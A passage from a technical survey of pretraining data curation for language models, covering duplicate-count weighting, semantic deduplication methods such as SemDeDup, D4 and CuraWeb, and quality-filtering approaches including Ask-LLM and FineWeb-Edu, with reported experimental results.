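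The weights cannot replace a quality filter either. In *Comparison with DCLM-baseline*, a TxT360 developer reported that an 8-billion-parameter model scored about 36 per cent on MMLU after training on about 800 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, but close to guessing after the same amount of TxT360.

*K2-V2* (December 2025) describes a later, much larger run that used the same weights. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens. Its developers chose the weights by judgement, after small preliminary experiments. The table shows how much of the training mix came from English web documents, grouped by number of copies. "Selected" pages are those rated best by a quality model and a formatting score.

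| Copies before deduplication | Weight | Selected pages | Other pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| 2 to 5 | 3 | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| 6 to 10 | 5 | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| 11 to 100 | 5 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| Over 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.003% |

Documents without copies make up 47 per cent of the other pages, but only 21 per cent of the selected ones. If both groups had the same weights, the difference comes from the selection and is further evidence that copied pages tend to be better. The table also shows that the weight of 10 for the largest clusters hardly matters. Deduplication had already cut each of those clusters to a single document, and repeating it ten times still produced less than 0.01 per cent of the mix.

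Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, which extends FineWeb to more than 1,000 languages, argue that the fixed thresholds in the TxT360 weights do not carry over from English to languages with less text, because copy counts are lower in a small corpus. They also object that the weights favour the most copied documents, which they found to be generally worse. They instead use quality filters to set the weights. After deduplicating each language across all snapshots, they recorded the share of documents the filters removed at each cluster size. For French and most of the other languages they checked, the removal rate was U-shaped, above average for documents without copies and for the most copied ones, and below average in between.

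The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, and any size with a removal rate above the overall average gets 1. Weights for the other sizes lie between these. With linear interpolation, the weight for a size with removal rate r is

w = 1 + 9(g − r)/(g − m)

where g is the overall removal rate and m the lowest rate for any size. If the filters remove 40 per cent of all documents and 20 per cent at the best cluster size, documents from a size with a rate of 30 per cent appear 5.5 times on average.

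Penedo and colleagues tested each step with 1.46-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens in each of nine languages. Deduplication across all snapshots generally improved the scores, though some languages gained little or nothing. Rehydration usually raised them further, including in languages where deduplication alone had not helped. This is better evidence than TxT360's because the models were trained on the same corpus with and without the rehydration weights. It also qualifies the earlier FineWeb result, since full deduplication need not be a mistake if the developer keeps the duplicate counts and uses them afterwards.

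Other projects have used copy counts in more limited ways. Salesforce treated them as one quality signal among several when developing xGen-small, a family of compact language models. The Portuguese corpus *Fine PT-PT Web* caps the weights of very large clusters.

SoftDedup, a method from 2024, is based on the opposite assumption. It estimates how common a document's wording is from the frequencies of short word sequences in the corpus, then lowers the chance of sampling common documents without deleting any. A unique page made of stock phrases loses weight, and so does a good article that many sites have reprinted, whereas rehydration gives that article more weight than a page with one copy. Compared with the raw crawl, both methods greatly reduce the influence of a template with 100,000 copies, and both keep at least one copy of every document. They differ in how they weight moderately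 copied text, where the results from FineWeb2 and from Fang and colleagues favour a higher weight.

### Spam, boilerplate and pages without copies

Copying is a sign of quality only when someone has judged the page worth keeping or reprinting. That is plausible for small clusters of duplicates, which the K2-V2 developers found often come from one page that its owner updates over the years, such as a staff list. Clusters of 1,000 or more were mostly disclaimers, terms and conditions, and other standard text. The number of copies doesn't reflect readers' opinions when a company repeats its legal notice on every page because its lawyers require it, or when a spammer makes a million pages because they cost almost nothing.

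How long a page stays online may therefore be a better signal than the number of copies. *K2-V2* recommends this measure as simple and effective, although it weights the model's training data by cluster size. Persistence is harder to inflate with a script, but it favours older text, because a page published last month cannot have lasted ten years. A staff list that stays online for a decade may also be less useful than a news report that disappears after a week.

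Pages without copies are lower in quality on average, but some are worth keeping. In K2-V2's mix, they supplied a fifth of the selected web text despite having the lowest weight. A quality classifier can find the good ones, whereas copy counts can't separate them from dead adverts. But classifiers make mistakes too. In one DCLM-Baseline cluster, Zyphra found near-identical pages with quality scores ranging from about 0.04 to 0.2. Small differences in wording can change a page's score considerably without changing the cluster size, which may be why Fang and colleagues got their best results by using both quality scores and copy counts.

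## Semantic duplicates: removing text that says the same thing

Hashing, MinHash and suffix arrays all compare wording, so they miss pages that give the same content in different words. Finding those pages requires comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents documents. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later projects have adapted. It halved the computation needed for training on a collection of web images, but saved much less on text. In later tests, quite different pages often had very similar embeddings.

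### Four classes of removable data

Abbas and colleagues sort the data that a developer might remove into four classes, roughly in order of how hard they are to find:

- Perceptual duplicates look identical to a typical person. In text, these are mostly exact copies.
- Semantic duplicates contain largely the same information but look different, like two crops of one photograph, or a sentence and a version of it with synonyms.
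- Semantically redundant data come from different originals but overlap in what they teach, like photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks. Each further example adds less.
- Misleading data make a model worse, so removing them improves it.

These classes are harder to tell apart in text than in photographs. C4 contains many pages that begin "You are visiting the placeholder page for", followed by a person's name. Abbas and colleagues class them as semantic duplicates, which is reasonable because only the name changes. The label fits salary calculator pages less well, because readers come for the figures that differ from page to page.

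The researchers' example of semantically redundant text is a group of adverts, mostly for Nike shoes. Different shops wrote them, and many share no template. Light pruning removed the placeholder pages but left most of the adverts, which disappeared only with much heavier pruning.

Whether two reports of one event are semantic duplicates or only redundant depends on where they came from. Two newspapers' rewrites of the same agency story are semantic duplicates, while articles by two reporters who attended the same press conference are only redundant, even if they are just as similar. An embedding doesn't record a text's origin, so a program that compares embeddings can't tell these cases apart. It may also treat a story and its next-day update as duplicates, even though the update corrects the casualty figure.

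Translations fit the definition of a semantic duplicate well, since they share nearly all their information and almost none of their words. But a model that knows little French can still learn French from the French version of a page it has already seen. Kazdan and colleagues include translations among the semantic duplicates that act more like exact copies as models become more capable. Many pipelines never compare translations with each other, because they separate text by language before removing duplicates.

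### How SemDeDup works

SemDeDup has four steps:

1. A small existing model processes each document, and the program stores the resulting embedding. For C4, Abbas and colleagues used OPT, an open language model, in its 125-million-parameter version. They took the numbers in its last layer at the document's final token.
2. The program groups the embeddings with k-means. This procedure places k centres among them, assigns each document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats. The researchers used 11,000 clusters for C4 and 50,000 for images.
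3. Within each cluster, the program compares every pair of documents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A pair counts as duplicates if its similarity is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the developer chooses.
4. The program sorts each cluster from the document farthest from the centre to the nearest, then drops every document that is too similar to an earlier one.

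For embeddings x and y, the cosine similarity is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |x| and |y| are the lengths of the two vectors.

Clustering is what makes the method affordable. Comparing all n documents with one another takes about n² comparisons. If k-means produces k clusters of equal size, each holds n/k documents and needs (n/k)² comparisons, so the total is

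k × (n/k)² = n²/k

For a collection of 440 million images, this cuts the number of comparisons from about 1.9 × 10^17 to about 4 × 10^12. Adding more clusters eventually stops reducing the total computation, because k-means has to compare every document with every cluster centre. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, clustering and comparing took 164 GPU-hours with 10,000 clusters, and between 101 and 110 GPU-hours with 25,000 to 70,000 clusters. Training a model on the full collection took 11,541 GPU-hours.

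Searching only within clusters misses duplicates that fall in different ones. To estimate how many SemDeDup missed, the researchers also searched the 20 nearest clusters. With 50,000 clusters, SemDeDup found about 95 per cent of the duplicates when it kept 63 per cent of the images, and 89 per cent when it kept 40 per cent.

Step 4 can also remove too much. In the published pseudocode, it removes a document if it resembles any earlier document in the cluster, even one it has already removed. A chain of matches can therefore remove a document that has little in common with the one kept, as in MinHash clusters.

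### Results on images and on text

The images came from LAION, a collection of web images with captions. Its makers had removed duplicates only by web address, and many duplicates remained. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. At a strict threshold of ε = 0.03, half the images had at least one duplicate.

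Abbas and colleagues trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, for 32 epochs on the data left after pruning, so training on half the data took half the compute. With half the data, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell by 0.47 points, from 68.7 to 68.3 per cent. A model trained on a random 60 per cent of the images scored only 66.1. The effect across 24 tasks is unclear because the paper gives two different averages for the model trained on half the data, 54.6 and 52.4. The model trained on all the data averaged 54.1.

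The text dataset, C4, had fewer duplicates left to remove because its makers had already deleted repeated three-sentence passages. Abbas and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models for one epoch on pruned versions of C4 and measured their perplexity on a mixture of other texts. The model trained on unpruned C4 had a perplexity of 47.1.

| Share of C4 kept | Removed at random | Removed by SemDeDup |
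|---|---|---|
| 96% | 47.8 | 47.2 |
| 80% | 50.7 | 49.0 |
| 20% | 95.1 | 70.2 |

SemDeDup chose which text to remove much better than chance, but after one epoch no model trained on pruned text beat the one trained on the full text. This was expected, since a smaller corpus meant a shorter run. When training continued for more epochs, models trained on heavily pruned text needed 10 to 15 per cent less compute to match the perplexity of the model trained on the full text. Keeping 80 per cent of the text saved about 5 per cent of the compute on one of the two test sets.

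Semantic matching had no clear advantage over MinHash in this experiment. With 96 per cent of C4 kept, SemDeDup gave a perplexity of 47.2 and the MinHash method of Lee and colleagues gave 47.3, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. According to a caption in the paper, SemDeDup can match the MinHash result while keeping only 80 per cent of the text, but the paper's table lists a perplexity of 49.0 at that level.

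The evidence for the 10 to 15 per cent saving comes from the small models. Abbas and colleagues also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters, but these add little. The team lowered the learning rate to stabilise training, and the larger model trained on the unpruned text ended with a worse perplexity (55.7) than the small one. Removing 4 per cent of the text with SemDeDup lowered the larger model's perplexity to 54.9, but removing 4 per cent at random also lowered it, to 55.2. Each figure comes from a single run.

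### D4 and the crowded parts of the web

Later in 2023, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, in *D4*, extended the method and tested it on much larger language models. They combined SemDeDup with SSL Prototypes, a method from image recognition that removes the most typical examples. It clusters the embeddings and discards the items nearest to each centre, so that unusual items make up more of what is left. (The theory behind this belongs to the debate over scaling laws.)

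SSL Prototypes does not work well on raw web text, because templates distort the clusters. Thousands of pages from one template form a dense clump of embeddings, and k-means spends centres on such clumps that it could have used to separate topics. D4 therefore proceeds in three steps:

1. SemDeDup removes a quarter of the documents, mainly to thin out these clumps.
2. K-means clusters the remaining documents afresh.
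3. SSL Prototypes discards the documents nearest to the new centres until the target share remains. To keep a quarter of the original documents, it keeps one in three at this step.

When Tirumala and colleagues skipped the second step and reused the old clusters, perplexity got worse on every group of test texts.

The D4 experiments started from Common Crawl text that had already been through quality filters and MinHash. The main comparison used two models of 6.7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. One was trained on a random sample, and the other on the quarter that D4 selected from a pool four times as large as the training budget. The D4 model reached the random-sample model's final perplexity with about 20 per cent fewer training steps, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.25. By the end of training, its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was 2 per cent higher.

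Training for fewer steps saved about 4,300 GPU-hours, but selecting the data required embeddings for 400 billion tokens, which took 888 GPU-hours to compute. The net saving was therefore 3,412 GPU-hours, or about 16 per cent of the training compute rather than 20. The compute needed for embedding depends on the amount of text, not on the model to be trained, so it is larger relative to training compute for small models. The researchers estimate net savings of 20 to 22 per cent for models with 65 and 175 billion parameters, but these are projections from smaller runs.

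In tests with 1.3-billion-parameter models, SemDeDup and SSL Prototypes each helped alone, and D4 did better than either. The two methods remove many of the same documents, since both thin out the dense regions around cluster centres. It is uncertain how much of the gain depends on semantic matching, because the MinHash step before it used only 20 hashes per document, compared with 9,000 for RefinedWeb. The researchers suspect that a stricter setting would have caught more templates and left less for SemDeDup to remove.

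D4 removes some useful text. One of its tight clusters consisted of pages about Indian villages, all built from one template, each with its own population and number of farm workers. Another cluster listed suspended Californian companies. A model probably needs only a few of these pages to learn the template, but removing a page also removes its facts.

### Why perplexity on web text got worse

Training on the selected text improved perplexity on books, patents, subtitles, forum posts and instructions with answers. The models did worse on held-out web pages, and their results there declined further as selection became stricter.

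To find out why, Tirumala and colleagues found the nearest training document for each test document. Test pages from the web were much closer to the training data than other test texts. The closest test documents had been the easiest to predict before selection, and their perplexity rose the most afterwards. Selection thins out the crowded regions of the embedding space, where most web test pages lie.

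The researchers conclude that perplexity on web pages is a poor guide to a model's general ability. Across their 1.3-billion-parameter runs, models with better perplexity on web pages tended to have slightly lower accuracy on the language tasks. Models with better perplexity on instructions with answers tended to have higher accuracy, as expected. This supports the researchers' choice of test text, but it doesn't establish a general rule, because all the runs used the same few selection methods. A developer who wants a model of the web as it is, including adverts, would still consider worse perplexity on web pages a loss.

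### Selected text repeated against new text

D4's advantage so far came from choosing among more documents than the training budget could cover. Tirumala and colleagues also tested D4 without that surplus, using 1.3-billion-parameter models with a budget of 40 billion tokens and a pool of the same size. One model trained once on the whole pool. Two others each trained twice on half of it, one on a half chosen at random and the other on a half chosen by D4. The table shows the perplexity of all three models.

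| Training text | Non-web text | Instructions with answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion tokens, random, one epoch | 16.27 | 14.19 |
| 20 billion tokens, random, two epochs | 16.39 | 14.37 |
| 20 billion tokens, selected by D4, two epochs | 16.10 | 13.85 |

Repeating random text was slightly worse than using new text, as earlier work on repetition would predict. Training on the selected half twice was better than training on everything once. The improvement on non-web text was about 1 per cent in perplexity, or 0.01 in loss, which is small but well outside the variation across three runs.

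With the selection method held fixed, new documents were usually better than repeated ones, so the result doesn't mean that repetition is good in itself. Two epochs of selected text beat new random text, but close to five did worse.

### What an embedding treats as similar

All of these methods depend on the embedding, and the one that Abbas and Tirumala used has known faults. Albalak and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models such as OPT, which process text only from left to right, produce poor embeddings unless trained to do so. When Tirumala and colleagues inspected their clusters, they found that the endings of documents had too much influence, with pages that closed with the same sales phrase placed in the same cluster. This helps to find templates, but it could also group unrelated articles that have the same email address at the bottom.

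Embeddings from models trained to compare sentences gave better results than OPT's when the language model being trained had up to 1.3 billion parameters, but OPT's were better at 6.7 billion. The sentence models accept only a few hundred tokens and ignore the rest of a document, so two encyclopaedia articles with similar introductions can get similar embeddings even if everything that follows is different. D4 removed far too many long documents when it used these embeddings. Li and colleagues also tried SemDeDup for DataComp-LM, with a different embedding model, and it made the trained model worse. They suspected that the embeddings were the cause.

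### CuraWeb and its voting rule

Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan, who developed CuraWeb, measured how often embeddings are wrong. They had GPT-4o judge pairs of web pages at different levels of cosine similarity and used its labels to compare four embedding models. One model gave too much weight to the beginning of a page, and more than 40 per cent of its closest matches were false. The team chose EmbeddingGemma, a 300-million-parameter model, as the most accurate.

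Even with this model, 37.5 per cent of the pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more were not duplicates. Between 0.95 and 0.96, just above a commonly used threshold, more than half of the pairs were false matches. Technical pages are especially prone to false matches because they share so much vocabulary. Two pages on different theorems may use nearly the same terms.

CuraWeb's pipeline therefore requires more than one match before it removes a page. Each match adds up to 8 points to the page's score, with closer matches adding more, and the pipeline removes the page when its score reaches 10. Two matches with a similarity of 0.95 are enough for removal, as are five at 0.90.

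| Cosine similarity | Points per match | False matches, single pairs | False matches, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96 to 0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

The rule spares pages that have only one close match and mainly removes pages from large groups, such as the tax and salary calculators, where some clusters held hundreds of thousands of documents. But more than a fifth of the matches in every band were still false. Li and colleagues argue that the risk of error shrinks exponentially with each further match required, which would be true if the errors were independent. Two matches above 0.99 would then both be false only about 14 per cent of the time (0.375 squared), half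 the rate they measured. The errors are probably correlated, because a physics page falsely matched to one other physics page tends to be falsely matched to several.

The semantic step removed 19 per cent of the CuraWeb documents left after MinHash, reducing them from 7.97 billion to 6.42 billion. It also lowered the share of science and technology pages from 25.1 to 19.5 per cent. If these shares hold for the whole corpus, the step removed about 37 per cent of the science and technology pages but only 13 per cent of the others. Some of the removed pages were surely calculators and unit converters, so the loss may be smaller than it looks. Still, science and technology pages are the kind of text the voting rule was meant to protect. The developers' average quality score hardly changed, from 0.300 to 0.302, so the removed pages were about as good as those that stayed.

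Li and colleagues tested the effect on training by comparing semantic deduplication with exact deduplication, keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. They report that performance was substantially worse without the semantic step, but they plot the two curves without giving scores, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

Models of 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of the finished corpus, CuraWeb, averaged 48.1 per cent on ten benchmarks, compared with 46.3 for DataComp-LM's corpus, the best of the four other corpora tested. At 1 trillion tokens, the lead over DataComp-LM's corpus was 1.95 points. Much of this lead must come from other parts of the pipeline. The final stage samples documents by a weighted sum of quality and diversity, where the diversity score favours documents in loose, isolated clusters. This stage raised the share of science and technology pages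 to 33.6 per cent.

### Other tests and current practice

*ManufactuBERT* (Armingaud and Besançon, 2025) reports a larger saving for a specialised model. Armingaud and Besançon continued training RoBERTa, an older model that learns by filling in hidden words, on 21 million FineWeb pages about manufacturing. MinHash and SemDeDup together removed about 80 per cent of the pages. On a task of labelling technical terms, the model trained on the remaining pages took 35 per cent fewer steps to match the final score of the model trained on all of them. Counting the energy used for deduplication, the net saving was 32.8 per cent.

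The benefit can't all be attributed to SemDeDup, because the comparison model trained on text that had been through neither MinHash nor SemDeDup. MinHash alone would have removed many of the copies that FineWeb keeps from different snapshots. The two models also had similar scores by the end of training. The model trained on deduplicated text averaged 82.6 on six labelling tasks, compared with 82.5 for the other, and both scored about 81.8 on a general language test.

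Armingaud and Besançon also report two changes that brought no improvement. One was comparing passages of 512 tokens instead of whole documents, which took more computation. The other was applying D4's last two steps to the deduplicated corpus and keeping three quarters of what remained. They tracked these runs on one task and for only 12,500 steps, so they could have missed a small benefit. D4's original gains came from a pool four times the size of the training budget, whereas here each further cut left less text to train on.

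Developers of large models disagree on whether the extra step is worth it. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, says its developers used SemDeDup because many pages with high quality scores were made from templates, and MinHash could not remove them. The best-scoring pages were used more than three times in training, so any templated pages among them would have been repeated too. The report does not compare results with and without SemDeDup. The three stages in *Olmo 3* all compare wording, as do those in *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Unlike SemDeDup, which finds matches that MinHash misses, Beam's last stage uses edit distance to reject MinHash matches that are too loose.

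## Redundancy against quality: which documents are worth dropping

Deduplication, SemDeDup and D4 all prune for coverage. They drop text that resembles other text in the corpus, so that what remains spans as much of the corpus as possible. A document's value therefore depends on what else the corpus contains. Pruning for quality drops documents that are poor in themselves. The two aims can conflict. A coverage method tends to keep a page of random characters because it resembles nothing else. The ten-thousandth clear explanation of photosynthesis scores well for quality, but a model learns little from it.

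In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024) compared selecting documents for coverage with selecting them for quality. They designed Density sampling for coverage and Ask-LLM for quality, and tested 19 selection methods in all.

### Density sampling and Ask-LLM

Density sampling estimates how crowded the embedding space is around each document. The program adds up the document's similarity to every document in the corpus:

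score(y) = Σ k(x, y), summed over all documents x

The kernel k is large when two embeddings are close and falls towards zero as they move apart. The program then keeps documents with probability proportional to 1/score, a technique known as inverse-propensity sampling. If a thousand near-identical pages sit in one clump, each has a score of about 1,000, while an isolated page has a score of about 1. Each page in the clump is therefore a thousand times less likely to be kept, so the whole clump contributes about as much as the isolated page.

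Sachdeva and colleagues prove that with enough data the sample spreads evenly over the embedding space. Documents occur with density P(x) and the method keeps them with probability proportional to 1/P(x), so the two cancel. The printed pseudocode omits the inversion and would favour crowded regions, but the text and the proof include it. To avoid comparing every pair, the program uses 1,000 hash functions that tend to send nearby embeddings to the same counter, and takes the average count as the score. For the 364 million documents in C4, this needed two passes and 80 megabytes of memory.

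Ask-LLM puts each document into a prompt for a language model that follows instructions. The prompt asks whether the text contains an informative signal for pretraining, and adds that a good example is well formatted, holds some usable knowledge of the world and contains nothing harmful. The score is the probability that the model gives to the answer "yes":

score(x) = P("yes" | prompt containing x)

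The program keeps the documents with the highest scores. The scorers were Flan-T5 models in five sizes.

An older quality method, perplexity filtering, runs a language model over each document and keeps those that the model predicts best. This removes garbled text, but it can favour redundancy, because a page that repeats one phrase over and over is very easy to predict. It also penalises rare names and subjects. The researchers cite an informative page about an art installation in Manchester, which had high perplexity because of its unusual words. Ask-LLM scores showed no correlation with perplexity scores, but some of them are odd too. One page on the researchers' list of good examples gives a single journal citation in three formats, and the largest scorer placed it in the top 0.1 per cent of the corpus.

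### Results on C4

The researchers trained T5 models of 60 million and 800 million parameters, which learn by filling in missing passages. They selected between 10 and 80 per cent of C4's 184 billion tokens and trained every model on 524 billion tokens. They added no new text to replace what they removed, so a smaller selection meant more repetition. Training ran for just under three epochs on the full corpus and about 14 on a fifth of it.

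They summarised 111 test tasks in a measure called over-scaling, the share of the gap to the next larger model that better data closes. For the 800-million-parameter T5-Large, the next size is T5-XL, and over-scaling is the average over all tasks of

100 × (P_selected − P_full) / (P_XL − P_full)

P_selected is T5-Large's score after training on the selected text, P_full is its score after training on all of C4, and P_XL is T5-XL's score after training on all of C4. A value of 100 means that selection raised T5-Large's score to that of T5-XL, and a negative value means that selection lowered T5-Large's score.

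| Selection method | Share of C4 kept | Over-scaling, T5-Small | Over-scaling, T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-LLM | 20% | +4.2 | +33.0 |
| Density | 20% | −2.1 | +2.8 |
| SSL Prototypes | 25% | −8.0 | +0.2 |
| Random | 20% | −0.2 | −6.5 |
| SemDeDup | 25% | −4.5 | −20.5 |
| Perplexity filtering | 20% | −7.8 | −32.7 |

Coverage sampling did about as well as training on the full corpus, and Ask-LLM did better. Density sampling also preserved perplexity on C4 better than any other method, as expected, since it tries to represent the whole corpus.

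Over-scaling makes the differences look larger than they are. It divides each change in score by the gap between T5-Large and T5-XL, so on a task where T5-XL barely beats T5-Large, a tiny change becomes a large percentage. Averaged over the paper's eight groups of tasks, the same T5-Large runs scored 55.9 with all of C4, 56.7 with Ask-LLM, 55.8 with SemDeDup, 55.6 with random selection and 54.6 with perplexity filtering.

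The best-known claims for Ask-LLM are that it beats training on the full data after rejecting 90 per cent of it, and that models converge up to 70 per cent faster, but these results come from different settings. In the first, the model made about 28 passes over the best tenth of C4. In the second, T5-Large trained on the best 60 per cent and matched the full-data run's performance 70 per cent sooner.

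Neither figure includes the compute used for scoring. Scoring a token takes a third as many operations per parameter as training on it. The main scorer has about 3 billion parameters, so scoring C4 once takes roughly 44 per cent as much compute as training T5-Large. Even if training needed 70 per cent fewer steps, a single run would save only about a quarter of its compute overall. Sachdeva and colleagues reply that developers can reuse the scores for many runs. Their smallest scorer, with 60 million parameters, would add only about 1 per cent to the compute for training T5-Large, and it still outperformed most other methods.

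### Why SemDeDup did worse than chance

In its developers' own tests, SemDeDup cut training compute on C4 by 10 to 15 per cent. Here it did worse than random selection on T5-Large. The amount of repetition differed between the two tests, but that can't be the only reason. T5-Large made about 11 passes over the quarter of the data that SemDeDup kept, yet it lost less performance with a smaller random sample that it went through 14 times.

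The baseline was also harder to beat. Abbas and colleagues compared their pruned runs with a model that had trained on C4 once, while the full-data model here had nearly three passes. C4 had few near-duplicates left, so cutting it to a quarter meant deleting many pages that merely shared a subject with another. Abbas and colleagues measured perplexity, whereas most of the tests here came after fine-tuning the model on a task. They also used a different architecture, training models that only predict the next token.

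These differences apply equally to SSL Prototypes, which used the same embeddings and clusters and kept the same amount of text, yet scored +0.2. That suggests the gap comes from which documents SemDeDup chose, or from chance. Chance is plausible because SemDeDup did better than SSL Prototypes on T5-Small. The 170 pretraining runs covered 19 methods, two model sizes and five selection rates, which left little room to repeat any setting. The result is weak evidence against semantic deduplication itself, but it suggests that heavy pruning by similarity is risky when no new text replaces what was removed.

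### Learned quality filters

In 2024, Li and colleagues repeated part of the comparison for DataComp-LM, using 1.4-billion-parameter models and a much larger pool of text. They had already filtered the text with RefinedWeb's rules and removed duplicates.

| Added selection step | Score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| Classifier on words and word pairs (fastText) | 30.2 |
| Perplexity filtering | 29.0 |
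| Ask-LLM | 28.6 |
| None | 27.5 |
| SemDeDup | 27.1 |
| Most linked-to pages (PageRank) | 26.1 |

Perplexity filtering went from last place to slightly ahead of Ask-LLM. Much of this change may come from the model used to compute perplexity. Sachdeva and colleagues used T5 models trained on C4, so a low perplexity meant a page was typical of C4. Li and colleagues used a model trained on Wikipedia, books and academic papers, so a low perplexity meant a page resembled edited prose. Perplexity filtering's 0.4-point lead over Ask-LLM is well within normal variation, but the classifier's 2.7-point lead over no filter is not.

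That classifier, fastText, is one of the simplest available, and its success depended on its examples of good text. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were ordinary web pages, and the good examples were instructions with answers and highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. With these examples, a model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia and 37.5 when they came from a mixture like the one used for GPT-3. Keeping the top 10 per cent of documents worked better than keeping 15 or 20 per cent, which scored 39.8 and 38.7. Adding Wikipedia, books and code to an early version of the filtered corpus lowered a smaller model's score by 1.6 points, although the same mixture improved results for every weaker corpus.

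For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues defined quality as educational value. They had Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, with instructions to focus on school-level knowledge so that research abstracts would not dominate. They trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, then kept only pages that scored at least 3, which held under 9 per cent of FineWeb's tokens. For 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens, this filtering raised accuracy from 33 to 37 per cent on MMLU and from 46 to 57 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions.

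Li and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 140 billion tokens, and these scored 44.1 with their own corpus and 38.7 with FineWeb-Edu. Both scores come from question-heavy evaluations, which may favour a filter that selects questions with answers.

Filters of this kind seem to work mostly by removing bad text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that they give high scores to pages that are very different from most of the poor ones, and that the gains do not come from making the selected text more like the good examples. In some tests, models trained on filtered web text beat models trained directly on the good examples, even when there was enough of both. This fits Zyphra's suggestion that strict quality filters now remove much of the spam that deduplication used to catch.

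Newer work also shows the general benefit. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models of several sizes, trained on 172 billion tokens, clearly outperformed models trained on randomly selected text on eight tasks. Its filter also beat FineWeb-Edu's, but the two used different language models as judges, so the result doesn't establish which filtering method is better.

### What a quality score can lose

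Filtering by a single quality score tends to narrow the range of subjects. FineWeb-Edu has more about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and less about business, law, film and travel. Li and colleagues at Meituan compared FineWeb-Edu with four other corpora while developing CuraWeb. They sorted pages into 26 topics and measured the spread as entropy in bits. The table below gives the number of equally common topics that would have the same entropy, calculated as 2 raised to the power of the entropy. The quality score comes from their own rating model, and the last column gives the averages from their 200-billion-token training runs.

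| Corpus | Quality score | Effective number of topics | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.610 | 13.3 | 44.3% |
| CuraWeb | 0.521 | 19.6 | 48.1% |
| Dolma 3 | 0.457 | 17.0 | 45.3% |
| DataComp-LM | 0.448 | 19.8 | 46.3% |
| Nemotron-CC | 0.392 | 20.8 | 45.7% |

FineWeb-Edu has the highest average quality score but the lowest benchmark average. If CuraWeb is excluded, the benchmark averages follow topic spread more closely than quality. A higher average quality score therefore need not give a better model, but we can't prove that topic spread was the cause from five corpora that differ in many other ways. FineWeb-Edu still did best on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science.

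Dialect and informal writing are also at risk, because the examples of good text used to train quality classifiers are mostly edited standard prose. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work in which classifiers removed good text in dialects and colloquial language. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, research papers and program code better than one trained on FineWeb, but predicted tweets in African American English and Reddit posts worse.

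Style can influence the rating too. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. This raised the average rating from FineWeb-Edu's classifier from 1.19 to 1.49. Across the three classifiers tested, roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance. Some of this may be reasonable, since a clearer page could be easier to learn from. But the original ratings are also partly at fault. On 100 pages where rewriting had changed the score most, human raters gave 0.77 points less than the language model did.

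A filter may also favour leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English and French models, hid 35 benchmark documents among 99,965 web pages and ranked them all with four classifiers. It argues that DataComp-LM's classifier in particular will raise the share of leaked text. If all 35 survived a filter that keeps a tenth of the pages, their share would rise tenfold. Li and colleagues had checked for leaked MMLU questions, and removing every match they found raised a 6.9-billion-parameter model's score from 51.8 to 52.7, so the leaks did not explain its result. But their check relied on matching text and would miss a reworded question.

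Most of these filters were also made for English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) notes that later multilingual methods often either need good examples in each language or have not been tested on languages with little text. Strict selection is harder when a language has little text to begin with. In the experiments for *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping a tenth of the Arabic pages left so little text that the developers had to copy those pages ten times.

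Recent pipelines respond by judging pages against others of the same kind. *Olmo 3* describes sorting web pages into 24 topics and then into 20 quality tiers within each, which lets the developers choose a different cut-off for every topic. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes separating mathematics, code and science from other pages before filtering. The usual rules would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens that Beam's developers kept in each of these technical categories, about 1.8 trillion in all. To compare possible filters, they divide the rise in average quality by the fraction of text removed:

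efficiency = (average quality after − average quality before) / fraction of tokens removed

A filter that removes a fifth of the tokens and raises the average rating from 1.5 to 1.6 has an efficiency of 0.5. Random removal has an expected efficiency of zero. The formula explicitly accounts for how much text is lost, but the quality ratings again come from a language model.

### The cost of scoring and how much to discard

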